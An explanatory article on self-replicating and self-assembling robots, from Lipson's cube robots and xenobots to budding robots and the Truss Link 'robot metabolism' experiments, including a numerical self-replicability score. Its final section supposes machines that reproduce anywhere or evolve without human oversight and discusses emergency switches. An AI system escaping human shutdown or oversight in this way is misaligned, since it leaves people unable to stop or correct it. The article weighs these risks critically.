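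Moshe Sipper, whose history of the field had appeared in 1998, saw the same limitation but thought the approach "opens up nice avenues". He imagined a car made of many identical modules that could repair itself after hitting a wall. *Robotics* suggested answering Chirikjian's criticism by starting with complicated blocks that work and gradually simplifying them, so that each new machine has more of the construction left to do. The suggestion is reasonable, but Festo's smaller cubes did not follow it, as they still contained motors and processors.

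### Physical replicators since the molecubes

The best-known replicators since 2005 are xenobots, small clumps of living frog cells that can move around in a dish. In 2021 a team that included Douglas Blackiston and Sam Kriegman, whose laboratory later built the metamachines, announced that xenobots could reproduce. As the parents move, they push loose stem cells into piles, and a large enough pile matures into a new xenobot.

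Xenobots are naturally round, but the team used an evolutionary algorithm to look for parent shapes that would reproduce more often. Blackiston and Kriegman show 49 such shapes. The parents that the team built in the laboratory were C-shaped, which helped them gather cells. Their offspring could also push cells together but were spheres, so the parents reproduced without replicating themselves accurately.

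A simulated trial described in Solar Daily also shows how quickly a line of xenobots can dwindle. Six parents built three piles large enough to become offspring, and only one of those built a pile large enough to produce another generation. Like the molecubes, the xenobots depended on prepared parts. People supplied the loose cells, and each cell, like each cube, already contained a full set of instructions.

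Engineers at MIT returned to mechanical parts in *Self-replicating hierarchical modular robotic swarms* (2022). They described construction robots made of small blocks that would use more of the same blocks to build structures and other robots, including larger ones. A four-cube stack could only add one more stack of the same size, but this kind of swarm would be able to choose whether to start on a structure or build more robots first.

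Lipson's laboratory at Columbia returned to self-reproduction in October 2026. In *Robotic Budding*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) use a single type of module, which has two motorised joints and a magnetic connector and folds from a flat shape into a three-dimensional one. Three modules make a robot they call a trilobite, and five make one they call a seal. The parent robot docks with spare modules one after another until they form a second robot with the same structure, which then separates. The parent keeps all its original modules, whereas the four-cube stack had to use one of its own cubes to start its copy.

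A human operator steers the parent through this process with a small set of commands. In that respect the new robots are less autonomous than the molecubes, which followed their program without an operator. Zhang and colleagues say the difficulty is getting real modules to collect, align, dock and separate reliably. They demonstrated the full process for both the trilobite and the seal, but describe these demonstrations as preliminary.

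## How far these machines replicate themselves and act without people

The simplest objection to calling the 2005 cube robots self-replicating is that they did not make new cubes. On this view, a stack that only arranges finished modules assembles a copy of itself, which falls short of self-replication.

Lipson and his colleagues replied that self-replication is a matter of degree, Live Science reported. They accepted that the robots depended heavily on their surroundings. They claimed in *Researchers build a robot that can reproduce* that "mechanical self-reproduction is possible and not unique to biology".

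In *Simplicity may be key to robotic self-reproduction*, Victor Zykov explained why it is hard to give a yes-or-no answer to whether a machine reproduces itself. The criteria are how closely the copy resembles the original, how much the environment helped, and how complex the machine is compared with its parts, and none of these has a natural cut-off. An animal ranks far above a two-part robot because it has many more parts, reproduces in varied conditions and needs no external power supply. The cubes do well on resemblance but poorly on the other two criteria.

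### A score for self-replication

Lipson and Bryant Adams, a mathematician who also co-authored the work on the cubes, developed a way to measure self-replication numerically. Adams and Lipson (2003) proposed a first version, and they published a fuller one in 2009 as *A Universal Framework for Analysis of Self-Replication Phenomena*. Their score, self-replicability, depends on both the system and its environment. For example, they say snowshoe hares replicate well in a northern forest, poorly in a desert and abysmally in deep space.

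To calculate the score, one first decides how closely something must resemble the system to count as another one. The system's presence is then the share of things in the environment that pass this test. Next, one imagines two environments that are as alike as possible, except that only one of them contains the system at the start. One adds up the presence in each over a long future period and compares the totals:

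self-replicability = log(total future presence with the system ÷ total future presence without it)

The final score is the value this approaches as the period grows without limit. A positive score means that putting the system there leads to more such systems later, zero means it makes no difference, and a negative score means it leads to fewer. Adding up over time matters for something like adult mayflies, whose score would otherwise vary greatly depending on when somebody counted them. The score uses a logarithm because many populations grow exponentially, so even a slightly earlier start could otherwise produce an enormous difference.

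Adams and Lipson give the example of a crystal-like system that grows exponentially once a seed exists, by a factor of about 2.72 per unit of time. One environment starts with a seed, while in the other a seed has a chance c of arising unaided in each unit of time. The score is log(1 − 1/log(1 − c)), using natural logarithms.

In this formula, −1/log(1 − c) is the average wait for a seed to arise unaided. If c is 0.1, the average wait is about 9.5 units. The ratio of the totals is 1 + 9.5, or 10.5, and its logarithm, the score, is 2.35. If c is only 0.001, the wait is about 1,000 units and the score rises to about 6.9. If c is 0.999, a seed will almost certainly appear at once anyway, so adding one makes little difference and the score is below 0.14.

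The same reasoning gives a stack of eight cubes a higher score than a stack of four. Loose cubes thrown together at random would form a working stack of eight less often than a working stack of four, so the total without the system is smaller for the taller stack and the ratio is larger. This assumes that both stacks copy themselves at the same rate, which Adams and Lipson thought very unlikely. They suggested equalising the rates by adding time-wasting instructions to the smaller stack's program. Otherwise, slower copying could cancel the advantage the taller stack gets from being less likely to form by chance, since going from three cubes to four had already roughly doubled the copying time.

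If a system could never arise unaided, the total without it is zero and the score is infinite. Adams and Lipson say this of Penrose's blocks, which he designed so that only a seed could start the copying. But their formal definitions leave the score undefined when a system cannot arise in one of the environments. Neither result is very informative. A concrete block that could never form unaided would also score infinity, even if it made no copies, because the total includes the original. Loose cubes on a laboratory table do not stack themselves, so the real cubes have the same problem.

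To get a finite score for Penrose's blocks, Adams and Lipson simulated a version in which two neutral units had a 1% chance of hooking together spontaneously whenever they collided, tilting left or right with equal probability. Collisions always started at the left end of the row. Without a seed, on average half the units ended up tilting right. With a right-tilting seed at the left end, all of them did, so the seed doubled the final population of right-tilting units and scored log 2, or about 0.69. With the same seed at the right end, 95% of the units tilted right in a row of 25, but only 62% did in a row of 400. The score for a seed in that position falls to zero as the row gets longer.

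Because the supply of units was limited, only the final populations affected the score, so a head start made no difference in the long run. A head start has a lasting effect in the crystal example only because the crystal never stops growing. Adams and Lipson did not calculate a score for the real cubes. They thought even finding a suitable model of a complex physical machine would be daunting, and they valued the measure mainly for comparisons.

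### The person at the feeding station

Gregory Chirikjian, the main critic of the cubes in 2005, preferred a sharper distinction between replication and self-replication. In a 2008 paper that Adams and Lipson quote, Lee, Moses and Chirikjian called a system replicating, but not self-replicating, if "an external agent partially or fully controls the replication process". They also had their own measure, based on the complexity of a robot's active parts and the connections between them. Using it requires knowing how the robot works, while Adams and Lipson's score requires only a count of the population.

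The two approaches differ over the person who refills the feeding stations. For Adams and Lipson, it makes no difference whether a huge pile of cubes lies ready at the station or somebody adds a new cube whenever the robot takes one. They thought Chirikjian's rule would allow the pile but not the person. If so, replacing the person with a hopper would turn replication into self-replication without any change to the robot. That seems wrong, because someone who refills a fixed spot supplies material but does not decide what the robot does with it, so it is doubtful that this person "controls" the process.

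The rule works better when a person steers, as in *Robotic Budding*, which is clearly replication but not self-replication. Adams and Lipson deliberately set aside the question of who is in control, so their score would treat the operator as part of the environment, like the table. To measure how much the operator matters, someone would also have to score the robot in an environment without one.

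Neither approach removes the original objection to ready-made parts, and Adams and Lipson's reasoning supports that objection. They consider a virus a more trivial replicator than a cell because it needs surroundings that already contain a cell's machinery. By that standard, the cubes are fairly trivial replicators too. In *Robotic Self-Replication*, Moses and Chirikjian (2020) reviewed the principles needed to make robots that replicate from raw materials, which was still a goal at the time.

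### GOLEM as a replicating robot

In 2000, Lipson and Pollack wrote that their evolutionary program, the software that turned its designs into solid models, and the 3D printer together "form a primitive replicating robot".

GOLEM did not literally reproduce itself. It produced crawling robots, which could not design or build anything. It did not produce another printer, computer or copy of the whole system. Unlike von Neumann's machine, GOLEM's printer could not have built a copy of itself from any description, since it could not even make the crawlers' motors.

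GOLEM made altered copies of robots' descriptions inside the computer. Nitschke and Eiben, in *From R.U.R. to Robot Evolution*, emphasise that this evolution happened only in simulation, though they mistakenly write that just one robot was built. Gross (2009) similarly complained that a group of projects, including GOLEM, was less self-organised than natural evolution.

Lipson and Pollack described life, leaving aside its chemistry, as an autonomous design process that controls a set of factories to generate and test physical things. GOLEM had a design process and one factory, but it did its testing in simulation. It resembled life in how it produced new designs, but it did not reproduce.

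### From autonomous design to robot metabolism

Lipson's publications use "autonomy" in different senses. In 2000, he and Pollack wanted machines to take over design and fabrication as well as power and behaviour. In 2005, Zykov and colleagues described the cubes as "autonomous modular robots", although people had designed and built them. The word fits only the cubes' copying sequence, which ran without an operator.

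By 2025 the emphasis had moved to upkeep. In *Robot metabolism*, Wyder, Bakhda and colleagues (2025), with Lipson as senior author, equate true autonomy with self-sufficiency. They argue that robots should be able to take in parts, discard broken ones and reuse material from other robots. They count this process as metabolism only if the robot grows without physical help from anything except robots made of the same components, and receives only energy and material in the form of robots or robot parts.

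Each module, called a Truss Link, is a bar that weighs 280 grams and extends from 28 to 43 centimetres. It has a motor for each end, batteries, a small computer and a Wi-Fi antenna. A magnetic ball turns freely at each tip, so links can join at many angles without careful alignment. A link detaches by pulling the magnet back inside its shell. Like the bars in GOLEM's robots, Truss Links move a structure by changing length.

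In the main experiment, six separate links formed a triangle and a three-pointed star, which then joined to make a flat diamond with a tail. This shape crawled off a ledge, leaned against an obstacle and folded itself into a tetrahedron. The tetrahedron then picked up a seventh link and used it as a walking stick. Wyder and colleagues call the result a ratchet tetrahedron and compare it to the tetrahedron that GOLEM had evolved 25 years earlier.

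The walking stick increased the tetrahedron's speed down a 10-degree slope by 66.5%. The measurements behind this figure are less straightforward:

| Robot | Links | Seconds per crawling cycle | Body lengths per cycle | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single link | 1 | 36 | 0.207 | 0.028 |
| Triangle | 3 | 36 | 0.057 | 0.017 |
| Tetrahedron | 6 | 36 | 0.267 | 0.006 |
| Ratchet tetrahedron | 7 | 16 | 0.198 | 0.149 |

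The robot with the stick was faster only because it completed more than twice as many cycles in the same time. It covered less ground in each cycle and was far more erratic. Wyder and colleagues also left out footage in which a robot got stuck or crawled off the course. The triangle was much slower than a single link, though unlike a single link it could steer around obstacles. 404 Media's *Pentagon Funded Experiment Develops Robots that Change by ‘Consuming’ Other Robots* was therefore wrong, in the triangle's case, to report that the whole moved faster with each piece consumed. The headline refers to partial funding from DARPA, the US defence research agency. "Consuming" is also a strong word, since the links joined together without being broken down.

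Other experiments tested repair. Robots crawled off a 30-centimetre ledge, came apart and in some attempts reassembled themselves. In other attempts, links rolled away or the operator gave up. A ratchet tetrahedron replaced its walking stick. It attached a spare link and dropped the "dead" one, which rolled down the slope. It then toppled over twice and picked up the spare. This took a little over six minutes.

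In the experiment closest to reproduction, one robot helped to make another. A ratchet tetrahedron on a raised platform reached down through a slot and lifted a joined star and triangle until they could close up into a tetrahedron. The new robot then crawled away. Wyder and colleagues adjusted the set-up over 61 trials, and after the last change they made three tetrahedra in ten attempts. Each new robot had six links and lacked the parent's seventh, which serves as a walking stick.

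People controlled the Truss Links throughout. An operator at a keyboard sent commands to individual links or started prepared movement scripts, and the links had no sensors for finding each other. People also built the slopes, the ledge and the obstacle. The operator needed 37 attempts to learn to fold the tetrahedron, while the team kept adjusting the course. The two conditions for robot metabolism rule out physical help but not guidance from an operator. The Truss Links had their own batteries, which the cubes of 2005 lacked, but the cubes could carry out the whole process without an operator.

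To find out what might happen without an operator, Wyder and colleagues simulated links that received random commands. The diamond with a tail formed in 44.3% of 2,000 20-minute runs, but the tetrahedron never did. Adams and Lipson's score depends on estimates like these of how readily a structure forms unaided, though the links in this simulation started in favourable positions. Wyder and colleagues concluded that more runs would eventually have produced a tetrahedron, and that links could "grow" even if they acted randomly. The operator's success shows that the step to a tetrahedron is physically possible, but not how long it would take by chance. Wyder and colleagues plan to replace the operator with sensors and learned controllers.

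### Whether such machines could become dangerous

In April 2000, Bill Joy, a co-founder of the computer company Sun Microsystems, warned in *Wired* magazine that robots, engineered organisms and nanotechnology posed a new kind of danger because they could replicate themselves. Lipson and Pollack cited Joy that August and wrote that "many, many further steps" remained before their own technology could become dangerous. They also argued for taking some of those steps, because they believed artificial systems had to leave simulation to learn, evolve and affect the physical world directly.

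Lipson has since defended self-reproducing robots mainly by pointing to their uses. In 2005, Science News Explores' *Machine Copy* reported that the researchers thought such robots would be useful and were far from nightmarish. Twenty years later, in Columbia Engineering's *Robots that Grow by Consuming Other Robots*, he acknowledged that the idea brings to mind "some bad sci-fi scenarios". But he argued that robots must learn to take care of themselves, because people are giving them more and more work and cannot be relied on to maintain them all.

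This is a reason to want such robots, but it does not show that they would be safe. The cubes' main safeguard is that they need people to supply their parts, and a robot that could look after itself would lack that safeguard. In the same announcement, Philippe Wyder looked forward to "a world where AI can build physical structures or robots" as easily as it now rearranges the words in an email. A capable AI would then be designing machines that have so far depended on an operator for every decision.

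Lipson's Columbia Engineering profile, *Hod Lipson*, still includes the question of whether robots can ultimately design and make other robots. On the university's *Moonshot* podcast in November 2026, he discussed why physical AI is so difficult and how engineers and AI might work together on new designs (Columbia Engineering, 2026). Such collaboration would involve people more than the GOLEM project did, since the GOLEM paper described carefully minimising human intervention.

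Nitschke and Eiben, who are among the researchers who most want robots to evolve physically, wrote in 2023 that real robots could not yet reproduce and evolve but that physical evolution seemed imminent. They warned that uncontrolled reproduction could run away and produce large numbers of potentially dangerous robots. They argued that nobody should set up a physically evolving population without an emergency switch. They recommended making all new robots in one central "birth clinic", because shutting it down would stop evolution. They were wary of robots that could reproduce anywhere, by some equivalent of laying eggs or dividing.

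Their own proposals would make this safeguard harder to use, because the switch would have to work from a great distance. They imagine dropping automated robot factories into remote and hostile places, where the machines would evolve to solve problems people do not know how to solve, "possibly without direct human oversight".

GOLEM comes close to the arrangement that Nitschke and Eiben prefer, because every robot had to come from a printer that people could turn off. The cubes and the budding robots are closer to the arrangement that worries them, because a parent can build a copy wherever it has suitable modules and power. For now, people can stop the copying by shutting down the workshop that makes the modules. A robot that could make its own modules from raw materials, as Moses and Chirikjian hope, would take away that control.
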